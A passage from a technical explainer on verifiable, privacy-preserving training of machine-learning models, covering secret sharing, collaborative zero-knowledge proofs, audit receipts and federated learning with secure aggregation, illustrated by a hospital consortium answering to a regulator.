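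The regulator could also repeat the encrypted run itself, since it would see only ciphertexts. The arithmetic is exact, so two honest runs of the same program should give identical ciphertexts. In one of Mihara's tests, a bootstrapping operation gave exactly the same result on a graphics processor as on an ordinary processor. The regulator could compare hashes after each update. Repeating the whole digit-recognition run would take 49 minutes on the same hardware, but the company would have to reveal its training recipe to the regulator.

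For simple convex models, the hospital group can check the result instead. Once it decrypts the weights, it has both the weights and the records in plaintext, so it can run the gradient test of Tan and colleagues itself and produce their optimum-vicinity proof for the regulator. The statement being proved has to allow for the slight shift in the optimum caused by replacing the activation function with a polynomial. The group should not let the company see whether the check succeeded, since the company could use that information to attack the key.

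## Adding secure multi-party computation: several owners, one proof

So far, one hospital group has held all the records. Now suppose the records belong to three separate hospitals, A, B and C, which want to train the network together but may not show their records to each other or anyone else. They could encrypt the records for a single company, as in the previous section, but then they would have to decide who keeps the key. With secure multi-party computation, they can train on secret shares using their own machines. The hospitals are real parties, unlike the imaginary ones in the MPC-in-the-head proofs described earlier. The regulator still wants a proof, but no single party now has the whole witness.

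### Computing with shares

Suppose hospital A holds the value 12 and hospital B holds 7, with arithmetic modulo 97. A splits 12 into three random pieces, 30, 50 and 29, which add up to 109, or 12 modulo 97. B splits 7 into 15, 61 and 28. In *replicated* secret sharing, each hospital then gets two of the three pieces of every number:

| Hospital | Pieces of 12 | Pieces of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 and 50 | 15 and 61 |
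| B | 50 and 29 | 61 and 28 |
| C | 29 and 30 | 28 and 15 |

Two of the three pieces reveal nothing about a number, because the missing piece could have any value. Any two hospitals together have all three pieces, so the records stay secret only if no two hospitals collude.

The hospitals add the numbers as in the earlier example with two servers. Without sending a message, they get 45, 14 and 57, which add up to 19 modulo 97.

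To multiply them, the hospitals need all nine products of a piece of 12 and a piece of 7. Each product involves pieces that some hospital already has, so they can divide the work:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{A:}\quad & 30\cdot 15 + 30\cdot 61 + 50\cdot 15 = 23 \\ \text{B:}\quad & 50\cdot 61 + 50\cdot 28 + 29\cdot 61 = 11 \\ \text{C:}\quad & 29\cdot 28 + 29\cdot 15 + 30\cdot 28 = 50 \end{aligned}$$

The results add up to 84, which is 12 × 7. Each hospital now has one piece of the product and needs a second before the next multiplication, so each sends its piece to a neighbour. The unmasked pieces could reveal information about the inputs, so before sending them the hospitals add random numbers that cancel out. If the random numbers are 40, 70 and 84, the pieces become 63, 81 and 37, which still add up to 84.

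Matrix multiplication needs fairly few messages, for the same reason as in MPC-in-the-head. Rounding and activation functions need many more, because the hospitals have to compare numbers that none of them can see.

### How fast is joint training?

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, trained four models in this way, using three machines on a fast local network:

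| Model | Training | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3,000 weights | 10 passes over census data | 119 seconds |
| Small image classifier, 431,000 weights | 20 passes over MNIST | 123 minutes |
| Larger image classifier, 3.9 million weights | 40 passes over CIFAR-10 | 15 hours |
| BERT language model, 85 million weights | 1 pass over 2,500 texts | 5.4 days |

They extrapolated BERT's time from part of the run. It is about three minutes per text, whereas Liao and colleagues measured 0.89 seconds for an ordinary fine-tuning step on a model 35 times as large.

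These times are for *semi-honest* security, which protects the records from participants who follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A *malicious* participant may send anything. In the multiplication above, hospital B could send 82 instead of 81, and the product would become 85 without anyone noticing. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) is about attacks on training under protocols with only semi-honest security.

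In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, protection against malicious participants raised the time for one pass over CIFAR-10 from about 28 minutes to 206 minutes, and for BERT from under six days to about 30 days. Over a simulated long-distance connection, even the semi-honest version, which lacks this protection, took about 20 hours per pass over CIFAR-10.

### Why the regulator cannot rely on the participants

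SPDZ, a widely used protocol with malicious security, attaches a tag to every shared number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key that the hospitals also hold only in shares. If the key is 10, the number 12 has the tag 120, or 23 modulo 97. A hospital that changes the 12 to 13 also has to raise the tag by 10, but it doesn't know the key and, in a large field, has a negligible chance of guessing it, so the others will notice the change.

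SPDZ protects an honest hospital even if the other two cheat together, but it does not protect the regulator if all three collude. By pooling their shares of the key, the hospitals could compute a valid tag for any number, and so invent a complete record of a training run that never took place. The regulator could take part as a fourth member and rely on its own honesty, but it would have to keep a machine running throughout the training. A foreign regulator would still have to trust that at least one of the four was honest.

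In 2014, Baum and colleagues introduced *publicly auditable* multi-party computation to solve this problem. The participants publish commitments to their inputs, and the protocol produces a proof that the result is correct for those inputs. Anyone can check the proof later without having taken part. In the original construction, the proof's size and checking time grew in proportion to the computation, which would be impractical for a long training run.

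### Making one proof together

Ozdemir and Boneh (2022), in *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, made such proofs short. Their idea is to run the proving program of an ordinary zk-SNARK as a multi-party computation. For the three hospitals, it would work as follows:

1. Each hospital publishes a commitment to its records and gives the others shares of them.
2. The hospitals train the network on the shares. They also keep shares of every intermediate value that the proof needs, so that together they hold the complete witness.
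3. Still working on shares, they check that the witness satisfies the statement.
4. Each hospital runs the proving program on its own shares. The hospitals exchange messages when the program has to multiply two secret numbers.
5. When the program produces part of the proof, the hospitals combine their pieces of it and hash the result to get the next challenge.
6. They publish the finished proof, and the regulator checks it with the usual verification program.

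This could easily have been hopeless, because proving and multi-party computation can each slow a computation down by a factor of thousands. But most of the prover's work is *linear*, which means that each hospital can do it separately on its own shares. The elliptic-curve commitments described earlier are an example. If a secret number $s$ is the sum of three shares, each hospital raises the public element $g$ to the power of its share, and the results multiply to the right value:

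$$g^{s_A}\cdot g^{s_B}\cdot g^{s_C} = g^{s_A+s_B+s_C} = g^{s}$$

The same applies to Fourier transforms and to dividing a secret polynomial by a public one.

Some proof systems also need long products of secret numbers, which seem to require one round of messages per factor. Ozdemir and Boneh avoid this with random masks $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ that cancel between neighbours:

$$(r_0\,x_1\,r_1^{-1})\,(r_1\,x_2\,r_2^{-1}) = r_0\,x_1x_2\,r_2^{-1}$$

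The hospitals can reveal all the masked factors at once and multiply them in public. They then use their shares of $r_0$ and $r_2$ to remove the remaining masks.

Hashing is much harder to compute on shares. Even hash functions designed for such uses need hundreds of multiplications, so building a Merkle tree on shares takes a lot of communication. Each hospital could instead build a tree of its own shares, but then the proof size and checking time grow in proportion to the number of hospitals. This affects transparent, hash-based proofs more than those based on elliptic curves. *Code-based Scalable Collaborative SNARKs* (Pappas, Papadopoulos and Papamanthou, 2026) proposes the first collaborative proof based on error-correcting codes in which the provers divide the work among themselves.

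### What sharing the prover costs

Ozdemir and Boneh tested three proof systems on statements with up to about a million constraints. Over a 3-gigabit-per-second connection, three provers with an honest majority took about as long as a single prover. Protecting against dishonesty by all but one prover took about twice as long, because SPDZ repeats the work on the tags. These ratios apply to statements with more than about a thousand constraints; for smaller ones, waiting for messages takes most of the time. The tests left out a preparation phase in which the provers generate shared random numbers. This phase should take only a few microseconds per constraint, compared with at least 200 for the proof.

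Each prover does about as much work as a prover working alone would, so the total cost rises faster than the proving time as provers are added. Ozdemir and Boneh estimate that a proof of a million constraints costs half a cent with one prover and three cents with two, including data traffic.

As participants are added, the honest-majority protocol slows down more than SPDZ does, because it needs more rounds of messages. A large group may therefore be better off with SPDZ even if it trusts most of its members.

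Two provers exchange about 134 megabytes for a million constraints. The transfer takes less than half a second at 3 gigabits per second but 18 minutes at 1 megabit per second. Hospitals with slow connections could send shares of their records to a few well-connected servers instead, as long as different organisations run the servers and do not collude.

#### Using more servers to save time

Later systems use *packed* secret sharing, in which one set of shares carries many secret numbers. With 128 servers and 32 numbers per set, each server does about 1/32 of the work. An early version, zkSaaS, still needed one powerful server for the hardest parts. In February 2024, *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues) removed this bottleneck for computations made of many identical parts. It uses Libra, a GKR-based proof system that, like many proofs of training, relies on sumcheck.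 Running on 128 small machines, the system proved a circuit of 8.4 million gates in 2.5 seconds.

*Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK and Its Application to Efficient Proof Outsourcing* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, June 2024) added a version for general circuits. For 16.8 million gates, this version took 4 minutes, compared with 1.5 hours on one machine. The Libra version took 8 seconds, compared with more than 2 minutes. *Collaborative zkSNARKs with Sublinear Prover Time and Constant Proof Size* (Fang, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK and Its Application to Fully Distributed Proof Delegation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) each introduced another system.

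| System, with 128 servers | Gates in the circuit | Speed-up over one prover |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February 2024 | 8.4 million | 19 times |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2024 (Libra) | 16.8 million | 21 times |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2024 (general circuits) | 16.8 million | 24 times |
| Fang and colleagues, July 2025 | 1 million | 36 times |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2025 | 2.1 million | Over 30 times |

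The speed-up weakens secrecy. In the June 2024 system, 33 colluding servers out of 128 may be enough to break secrecy, whereas an ordinary honest-majority protocol would withstand 63. Both 2024 papers tested only semi-honest versions, although the February paper also describes a maliciously secure one. Three hospitals also do not have 128 independent servers. If they rented them all from one cloud company, that company could reconstruct every record.

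### Who may collude?

A collaborative proof remains sound even if all the provers collude, because together they can do nothing that a single dishonest prover could not. The regulator can therefore believe the proof without trusting any hospital. Secrecy, however, holds only while the number of colluding hospitals is below the protocol's threshold. For three hospitals, replicated sharing tolerates one corrupt hospital and SPDZ tolerates two.

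Soundness still depends on a trusted setup in all three proof systems that Ozdemir and Boneh implemented, so the regulator or another outsider has to take part in the setup.

The proof also shows only that the provers together know a valid witness, not how many provers there were or whether each hospital contributed its own records. If this matters, the statement can require a valid signature from each hospital.

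Any hospital can also prevent the proof by refusing to continue. The regulator would then have no proof, but it would not be misled.

#### When the joint witness is false

A single prover knows whether its witness is valid and doesn't start a proof that would fail, but each member of a group sees only its own part of the witness and can't tell in advance whether the whole is valid. *Malicious Security in Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that running the joint prover on an invalid witness can leak the honest participants' inputs. Ordinary zero knowledge covers only true statements, so it doesn't prevent this leak. The hospitals therefore have to check the witness before they start the proof, as in the third step above.

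Even the outcome of that check reveals information. Suppose the statement requires that no patient appears in two hospitals' records. Hospital A could add a neighbour's identity number to its own data and see whether the check fails. If it does, A learns that the neighbour is a patient at one of the other hospitals. The hospitals should therefore consider what a dishonest member could learn by deliberately breaking each condition in the statement.

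Garg and colleagues also found that the standard ways of upgrading a protocol from semi-honest to malicious security are not always safe for proofs. But with an honest majority, several common proof systems don't need the upgrade during the proving phase. Goel explains that a cheating participant can add errors to the proof, but everyone can detect them by running the verifier (*Collaborative zk-SNARKs*, 2025). Garg and colleagues show that these errors reveal nothing about the other inputs. The earlier phase, when participants compute and check the witness, still needs full protection. Goel lists dishonest majorities and packed secret sharing as open problems, so the result does not yet cover the fastest systems.

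### Helen: joint training for linear models

Zheng, Popa and colleagues built Helen, a system from 2019 that lets several organisations train a linear model together. It protects each of them even if all the others are malicious. Helen is fast because a linear model does not need the individual records at every step. In linear regression, for instance, the gradient is proportional to

$$X^{\top}Xw - X^{\top}y$$

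so each hospital can compute $X^{\top}X$ and $X^{\top}y$ once and then put its records away. With 90 features, $X^{\top}X$ has 8,100 entries whether the hospital has a thousand patients or a million.

Each organisation commits to an encrypted summary of this kind. In every training round, it uses the summary to update its own version of the model and proves to the others in zero knowledge that it used the summary it committed to. The organisations then combine their versions using multi-party computation. Zheng and colleagues report that Helen is up to 100,000 times as fast as training with a general-purpose protocol of similar strength.

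The organisations make these proofs for one another, so Helen does not solve the regulator's problem. It also does not extend to the hospitals' deep network, because the way that network's gradient depends on the individual records changes after every update.

### Arc: audits after secret training

Lycklama and colleagues' system, Arc, covers neural networks and is designed for questions that come up after training. A patient might want to know why the network gave a particular diagnosis, or which training records influenced it. The hospitals can answer by running a second multi-party computation on the records and the network, but they could enter different data from those they used in training. Arc prevents this with a *receipt*:

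1. Before training, each hospital commits to its records. The machines that will do the joint training check that the shares they received match the commitments.
2. After training, these machines commit to the network and to the random choices, and jointly sign the list of commitments. Each hospital also signs it.
3. When the network makes a diagnosis, the patient gets the receipt, extended by commitments to the patient's measurements and the diagnosis.
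4. If the patient requests an audit, the hospitals and the owner of the network enter their data again. The auditing machines compare everything with the receipt and then compute the answer.

If someone's data do not match, the machines can tell who is at fault.

Recomputing a hash on shares for every check would be slow, so Arc compares the data at a random point. It treats a hospital's values $x_1, \dots, x_d$ as the coefficients of a polynomial, and the hospital publishes a polynomial commitment to it. For the check, the hospital adds a secret mask $\omega$, the machines draw a random $\beta$, and they compute and reveal

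$$\rho = \omega + x_1\beta + x_2\beta^2 + \dots + x_d\beta^d$$

The hospital then proves that the committed polynomial, with its mask, has the same value at $\beta$. For the values 3 and 4, a mask of 60 and $\beta = 5$, the result is 175, or 78 modulo 97. If the hospital had entered 3 and 5 instead, the machines would get 200, or 6 modulo 97, and the proof would fail. The machines can compute their shares of $\rho$ without exchanging messages, because $\beta$ is public.

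The table shows how much time these checks and commitments add to the training times given earlier. One alternative computes a SHA-3 hash on the shares, and the other commits to each number separately, as the earlier system Cerebro does. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated some of the longer times.

| Model | Arc | SHA-3 hash | One commitment per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5 seconds | 545 seconds | 570 seconds |
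| Small image classifier | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours | 22 hours |
| Larger image classifier | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours | 8 days |
| BERT | 11 minutes | 1.1 days | 16 weeks |

A patient's receipt is 720 bytes, however large the network and the training set are. With one commitment per number, a receipt for BERT would be 11 gigabytes.

The joint signature is the weak point for the regulator. It shows that the training machines agreed on the result, but they could also sign a network they never trained. Arc assumes that at least one of the machines is honest, and the fast protocol used in the tests requires two honest machines out of three. If a single company trains the network on readable records, Arc requires a zero-knowledge proof of training in place of the signature.

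| | Joint training with malicious security | Arc after joint training | Collaborative proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider check the result later? | No | Yes, by trusting the signers | Yes |
| What if all the computing parties collude? | They can invent a result | They can sign an invented result | They still cannot prove a false statement |
| When do the records stay secret? | Below the collusion threshold | Below the collusion threshold | Below the collusion threshold |

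### Why nobody has proved joint neural-network training

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a collaborative proof of neural-network training. The training proofs that *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes all have a single prover. Joint training without a proof has reached models with 85 million weights, and collaborative provers have handled circuits with about 134 million gates, but combining joint training with collaborative proving raises several problems.

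One is the arithmetic. Fast joint training often uses integers modulo $2^{64}$, because processors handle them directly, but the random checks in most proofs need a field. Modulo $2^{64}$, an error of $2^{63}$ disappears when multiplied by any even number, so a check that multiplies it by a random number would miss it half the time. Arc converts the shares to a field by splitting every number into bits, which is itself a joint computation. When the network makes a single diagnosis, this conversion accounts for 35% to 66% of the time Arc adds. To prove training, the hospitals would have to convert every intermediate value this way or do the whole training in a field.

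Rounding is also a problem, because many joint-training protocols use the random, mask-dependent rounding described in the section on single updates, which colluding hospitals could steer. Exact rounding prevents this but takes longer on shares. Lycklama and colleagues use exact rounding because other researchers had shown random rounding to be insecure, not to prevent steering.

The hospitals also have to exchange a lot of data. Ozdemir and Boneh show that if the provers hold additive shares of the witness, their communication must grow at least in proportion to the number of constraints. In the fine-tuning step from the section on costs, a model with 7 billion weights produced 4.3 billion attention scores. If each score needed one constraint, and two provers exchanged 128 bytes per constraint as in Ozdemir and Boneh's system, the scores alone would take 550 gigabytes of traffic per step,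 or about 24 minutes at 3 gigabits per second.

The proof must also use the records the hospitals committed to. Ozdemir and Boneh calculate that a proof about bank transactions needs about 364 constraints per transaction, 300 of them just to open the Merkle tree. A random-point check like Arc's could avoid most of this hashing.

Finally, the hospitals would have to join the proofs of thousands of updates while keeping the weights secret. *Collaborative Incrementally Verifiable Computation* (Aldema Tshuva, Garg and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of chaining for computations in general. Each update would also need a large circuit if every multiplication took one gate. Training a network with 10 million weights on 64 images takes about 1.9 billion multiplications, 14 times the 134 million gates above. Sumcheck can prove matrix products with far less work than proving each multiplication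 separately, so the size alone does not rule out such a proof.

For convex models, the hospitals can avoid most of these problems by proving that the finished weights are close to the optimum, as Tan and colleagues propose. The gradient over all the records is the sum of the three hospitals' gradients. If all three may see the weights, each can compute its gradient locally, commit to it and prove that it follows from its committed records. The hospitals then need a collaborative proof only to show that the three gradients and the penalty term add up to nearly zero. That statement involves a few numbers per weight, however many patients the hospitals have.

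## Linking the tools: federated learning and other hybrid designs

Joint training on secret shares is slow mainly because the hospitals have to multiply and compare numbers that none of them can see. *Federated learning* leaves them with only additions. Each hospital trains on its own records, unencrypted and on its own machines, and shares only the resulting change to the weights. In each round, a server sends out the current weights $w_t$. Hospital $i$, which has $n_i$ records, runs a few training steps and returns its *update* $u_i$, the difference between its new weights and the old ones. The server averages the updates, giving hospitals with more records more influence:

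$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\,u_i, \qquad N = \sum_i n_i$$

Every hospital sees the weights in every round, so the company would have to share its main asset with the hospitals, though not with the regulator.

The records stay at the hospitals, but an update can still reveal them. In the earlier two-patient step, the first patient's gradient was (−0.4, −0.8). Most models also have a constant term, whose gradient is the error, here −0.4. If a hospital sent an update based on this patient alone, the server could divide (−0.4, −0.8) by −0.4 and get the patient's measurements, (1, 2).

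### Adding updates that nobody sees

*Secure aggregation* lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to change one weight by 5, 12 and 7, with arithmetic modulo 97. Each pair of hospitals first agrees on a secret random mask, say 40 for A and B, 25 for A and C, and 61 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

$$\begin{aligned} \text{A:}\quad & 5 + 40 + 25 = 70 \\ \text{B:}\quad & 12 - 40 + 61 = 33 \\ \text{C:}\quad & 7 - 25 - 61 = 18 \end{aligned}$$

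The server adds 70, 33 and 18 to get 121, which is 24 modulo 97. This is the sum of the three updates. In practice, each pair expands a short shared seed into one mask per weight, so agreeing on a million masks takes no more messages than agreeing on one.

If C's connection fails, the masks 25 and 61 no longer cancel. Each hospital therefore gives the others secret shares of its seeds in advance, so that A and B can help the server remove C's masks. A dishonest server could falsely claim that C had failed, collect C's masks and use them to unmask C's message (18 + 25 + 61 is 7 modulo 97). To prevent this, each hospital usually adds a second mask of its own. The others then help remove either C's shared masks or C's own mask, but never both.

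Secure aggregation suits large groups better than small ones. If A and B share their updates with each other, they can subtract their 5 and 12 from the total and learn C's update, no matter how strong the masks are.

### What each hospital proves

Masking an update also hides any flaws in it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and cannot stop a participant from submitting a malformed update. A single malicious participant can manipulate the sum and prevent the network from converging, according to *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026). The hospitals therefore need to prove something about their updates.

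The strongest option is to prove the whole local training. Balan and colleagues describe two early examples. Rückel and colleagues did this for linear regression on committed data. In PTDFL, which has no central server, each participant sends an encrypted gradient with a proof that the gradient is correct. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) mentions others, including PZKP-FL, which covers both local training and aggregation, and Federify, which handles only a simple statistical classifier. *PoCoFL* objects that the prover must do extra computation for every training step and that each new algorithm needs a new construction.

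Many systems prove only a *norm bound*, a limit on the size of the update. In *TAPAS* (2026), which uses two servers, a client can prove that it masked its update correctly and that no entry exceeds a public limit. *Armadillo* (2025) limits the update's length, using the fact that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. Suppose the limit is 6 and the update is (3, 4). The client proves that it knows numbers for which

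$$6^2 = 3^2 + 4^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$$

where the first two squares come from the update and the other four fill the gap. For the update (5, 4), the gap would be 36 − 41 = −5, which is not a sum of squares. But modulo 97, −5 is the same as 92, which is $9^2 + 3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$. The client therefore also has to prove that all the numbers are too small for their squares to wrap round.

With three equally weighted hospitals and a norm limit of 6, a dishonest hospital can shift the average by at most 2 per round, but it can do so every round. *TAPAS* cites earlier work that considered such limits sufficient against poisoning, while George and colleagues cite attacks that stay within them. A regulator should side with George and colleagues, because a hospital could prove that an update meets the limit even if it made the update up without looking at any records.

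#### Proving a condition instead

PoCoFL is a compromise for groups such as a hospital consortium. Each hospital commits to its records and proves that, with the hospital's update added, the network's loss on those records is below an agreed limit. It also proves how many records it has, so it cannot claim extra influence. The proof does not cover how the hospital found the update.

George and colleagues built three other versions with different conditions:

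| Version | What each hospital proves | Hospital's proving time | Server's time | Does the server see individual updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The loss on its records is below a limit | 80 s | 121 s | Yes |
| Learning new tasks | The weights that mattered most for earlier tasks have changed little | 542 s | 569 s | Yes |
| Personalised networks | Its shared update follows from the agreed method for adapting the network to its patients | 640 s | 524 s | Yes |
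| Encrypted updates | The update's length is below a limit | 2.5 s | 31 s, including decryption | No |

The only version that hides the updates from the server therefore proves only a norm bound. It uses homomorphic encryption with a key split among three helpers, who must all take part in decrypting the sum. In the prototype, a trusted dealer generates the key.

These times are for five clients and small pictures of handwritten digits. In the standard version, a client's whole message is 105 kilobytes, including a 42-kilobyte proof, so the network probably has fewer than 65,000 weights. The proof also checks the loss on only four pictures. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pictures, a hospital would need more than five hours for a thousand of them.

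Proving a condition should take less work than proving the training, but these measurements do not show that it does. zkDL, described earlier, can prove 16 complete updates of a network with 10 million weights in about 13 seconds, although it uses a graphics processor and does not check where the batches came from. George and colleagues used EZKL, a general-purpose tool, and say their circuits could be made more efficient.

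They also simulated an attack in a system of 100 clients. In two of 100 rounds, a fifth of the clients sent in a model that always answers "0". The final accuracy was 49.4% when the server enforced the loss limit and 33.1% when it accepted every update. These tests generated no proofs. A dishonest client could commit to a data set containing only zeros, on which the attack model would always be right. George and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not show that the data are genuine, and suggest that clients register their data commitments when they join.

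#### Saving time on the proofs

*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) lets participants send updates immediately and produce the proofs in the background, with a grace period of two epochs. Training does not have to wait for the proofs, but a bad update may already have affected the network by the time the grace period ends without a proof.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, proposes proving only some layers, selected by a challenge. It reports a cumulative detection rate above 99.99% over 50 rounds. If the rounds are independent, a detection rate of 17% per round is enough to reach that total, so the figure does not show that a client that cheats only once is likely to be caught.

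Hospitals can also rely on trusted hardware, despite the weaknesses described earlier. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) uses this hardware to support claims about the training data and the algorithm.

### What the server proves

The server can cheat too. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that secure aggregation doesn't prevent a malicious server from changing the final sum. Proving that a plain sum is correct is fairly easy if the hospitals publish commitments that anyone can add together, but it becomes harder when the server also has to leave out suspicious updates.

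*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) proves both steps. Each client scales its update to length 1 and commits to the result and to the original length. The server adds up the scaled updates and computes each one's *cosine similarity* to the sum, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the scaled updates are (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (−1, 0). They add up to (0.4, 1.4), and their similarities to this sum are 0.93, 0.80 and −0.27. With a threshold of 0.7, the server keeps the first two updates and averages them at their original lengths.

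The similarity formula contains a square root and a division, so the proof compares squares instead. For an update $u$ of length 1, a sum $s$ and a threshold $T$, the server proves that

$$(s \cdot u)^2 \ge T^2\,\|s\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad s \cdot u \ge 0$$

Without the second condition, an update pointing in exactly the wrong direction would pass, because squaring removes the minus sign. For rejected updates, the server proves that one of the conditions fails. The proof hides whether an update was accepted or rejected, so the hospitals don't learn which updates the server rejected, or how many.

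Lesaignoux and colleagues tested the filter against six attacks, using networks for handwriting, tables and tweets, with 20 or 30 clients, of which up to 40% were malicious. Accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than in training without an attack. The drop was 2.8 points with the median of the updates, a standard defence that is harder to prove, and 1.8 with their own earlier method, which is also impractical to prove. They measured the proofs separately and report that these take minutes and need hundreds of megabytes.

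Their server sees every update unmasked. They chose not to hide updates from the server because filtering requires comparisons, which take a lot of computation on hidden values. The filter also poses a problem in medicine, because a hospital with unusual patients may honestly produce an unusual update. George and colleagues note that such filters often assume that clients have similar data.

### Drynx: a separate tool for each task

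Drynx (Froelicher, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues, 2019) is an early design that combines encryption, noise and proofs. Each hospital computes a summary of its records and encrypts it under a key that several computing nodes hold jointly. The nodes add up the summaries while they are still encrypted, so no single node sees a hospital's contribution. They can then add noise for differential privacy, taking turns shuffling an encrypted list of noise values so that none of them knows which value is used. Finally, they convert the result so that only the person who asked for it can decrypt it.

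Each hospital proves that its encrypted values lie in an agreed range, and the computing nodes prove that they carried out the additions, shuffles and conversions correctly. A separate group of nodes checks these proofs. None of the proofs shows that a hospital used real records or calculated its summary correctly.

Drynx trained a logistic regression model on 600,000 records from 12 data providers in less than two seconds, and checking took less than 22 seconds. As in Helen, described in the previous section, this speed depends on a summary that each provider has to compute only once, and a deep network has no such summary.

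### The same records in two number systems

Any design that combines tools has to ensure that they all use the same data. Otherwise a hospital could encrypt one set of records and prove its statements about another. Sharma left this gap open between training and matching records. *Commit-and-prove linking* prevents such a mismatch by having each tool work on its own commitment and adding a proof that the commitments contain the same numbers.

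If both tools use the same field and the same commitment, no additional proof is necessary. But suppose the encryption works modulo 101 and the proof system modulo 97. The number 100 stays 100 in the first system and becomes 3 in the second, so the hospital first has to prove in both systems that its values are small. It can then prove that they are equal as follows:

1. The hospital commits to the values 3 and 4 in both systems, and to the same random mask, 40.
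2. The verifier picks two random numbers, 2 and 5.
3. In each system, the hospital reveals the mask plus 2 times the first value plus 5 times the second, and proves that this total matches the commitments.

Both totals should be 40 + 6 + 20 = 66. If the second system contained 3 and 5, its total would be 71. The hospital could hide the difference by using 35 as the second mask, but it would have to know in advance that the verifier would pick 5. Real systems use much larger random numbers, or repeat the check, to make a correct guess very unlikely. The mask also has to be far larger than the rest of the total, or the total would reveal something about the values. One total can cover a million values, so the link itself can be short, but the range proofs take more work.

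The link is also harder to prove when the two proofs round the weights differently. If the training proof uses a scale of $2^{16}$ and a later proof of a diagnosis uses $2^8$, a weight of 0.08 becomes 5243 in the first and 20 in the second. The company then has to prove for every weight that the second number is the first divided by 256 and rounded to the nearest integer. Here that holds because 5243 = 256 × 20 + 123, and 123 is less than half of 256.

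### When secure parts make an insecure whole

Even with matching data, each tool's guarantees may fail when the tools are combined. Designers need a *composition argument*, in which they define security for the whole system and show that anyone who breaks the system must have broken one of its parts.

The correctness guarantees of individual proofs usually extend easily to a whole training run, because the chances of error at most add up. If five hospitals and a server each produce one proof per round, they produce 6,000 proofs in 1,000 rounds. If a false proof passes with a probability of at most $2^{-100}$, the chance that any false proof passes during the run is below $2^{-87}$. George and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for PoCoFL.

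Secrecy is less predictable, because two sums that may each be harmless to reveal can together expose a private update. If the updates from A, B and C sum to 24, and those from B and C sum to 19, everyone who sees both sums learns that A's update is 5. Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that dishonest behaviour can also turn a correctness problem into a privacy problem. For instance, a server that replaced all but one of the updates with its own could subtract those from the sum to recover the remaining one.

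The parts must also rely on compatible assumptions. George and colleagues consider dishonest clients and a dishonest server separately, and exclude collusion between them. In the basic version of Lesaignoux and colleagues' protocol, the server checks that each scaled update has the right length, so a server that colludes with a client could let an oversized update through. An optional proof by the client prevents this.

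A proof from one round must not be valid in another either. Lesaignoux and colleagues include the session and round number in every signature and every Fiat-Shamir hash, so nobody can reuse an old update. Their verifier reads the list of updates from a public board that nobody can edit, and rejects the server's proof if any update is missing. PoCoFL's proof covers only the updates that the server recorded, so the server could exclude a hospital by not recording its update. George and colleagues suggest adding a public log to prevent this.

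### What the finished network gives away

Zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation all protect the records during training and proving, but none of them prevents the finished network from revealing what it has memorised. *EIFL* (2026) adds encryption to keep the combined network secret from the server, but this does not stop leaks to the network's users.

Differential privacy limits this leakage, but the regulator then also needs a proof of the noise, like those for a single trainer described earlier.

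Federated learning also raises the question of who adds the noise. If the sum needs noise with variance $V$, each of the three hospitals could add noise with variance $V/3$. But if A and B collude, they can subtract their own noise, leaving only C's to protect its patients. To protect each hospital against the other two, all three have to add noise with variance $V$. The noise in the sum then has variance $3V$, which makes the network less accurate. With secure aggregation, each hospital also has to add its noise before the masks, so it has to prove that it drew the noise correctly without revealing it.

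### From raw records to a diagnosis

Ideally, the regulator could trace a diagnosis back to the original scans. For this, Balan and colleagues recommend separate proofs, each starting from the commitments produced by the one before. With a single proof, designers might have to rework it for every network and data format, and the company would have to prove the training again for every diagnosis. A proof system that suits training also may not suit diagnoses.

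In 2025 they found two main gaps. The first was between raw and prepared data, because hardly anyone had proved steps such as selecting records or converting images into a network's numerical inputs. The second was between training and use, because proofs of training and proofs of use often rounded numbers differently or used incompatible systems. They gave ZkAudit as an example of a system that links training and use.

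Later work has only partly closed these gaps. The 2026 systems of George et al. and Lesaignoux et al. link each hospital's commitments to the combined network, but neither proves the local training. Neither covers data preparation, so a hospital could still alter its measurements after the scan and before committing to them. In August 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still described the integration of cryptographic tools and AI as at a very early stage. No published system appears to cover the whole path from a signed scan to a diagnosis.

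### Which arrangement fits the hospital case?

The regulator sees neither the records nor the weights in any of these arrangements.

| Who else must not see what | Who must be convinced | Suitable arrangement | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the company may see the records | The regulator | The company proves its own training | Prototypes for networks with about 10 million weights, and for single LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion |
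| The company must not see the records | The hospital group and the regulator | Training on encrypted records, with proofs of encryption, training and decryption | Separate parts only; apparently no proof of a complete training run |
| The hospitals must not see one another's records, but may all see the weights | The hospitals and the regulator | Federated learning with secure aggregation and proofs by the hospitals and the server | Prototypes, mostly with small networks; those that hide the updates often prove only a norm bound |
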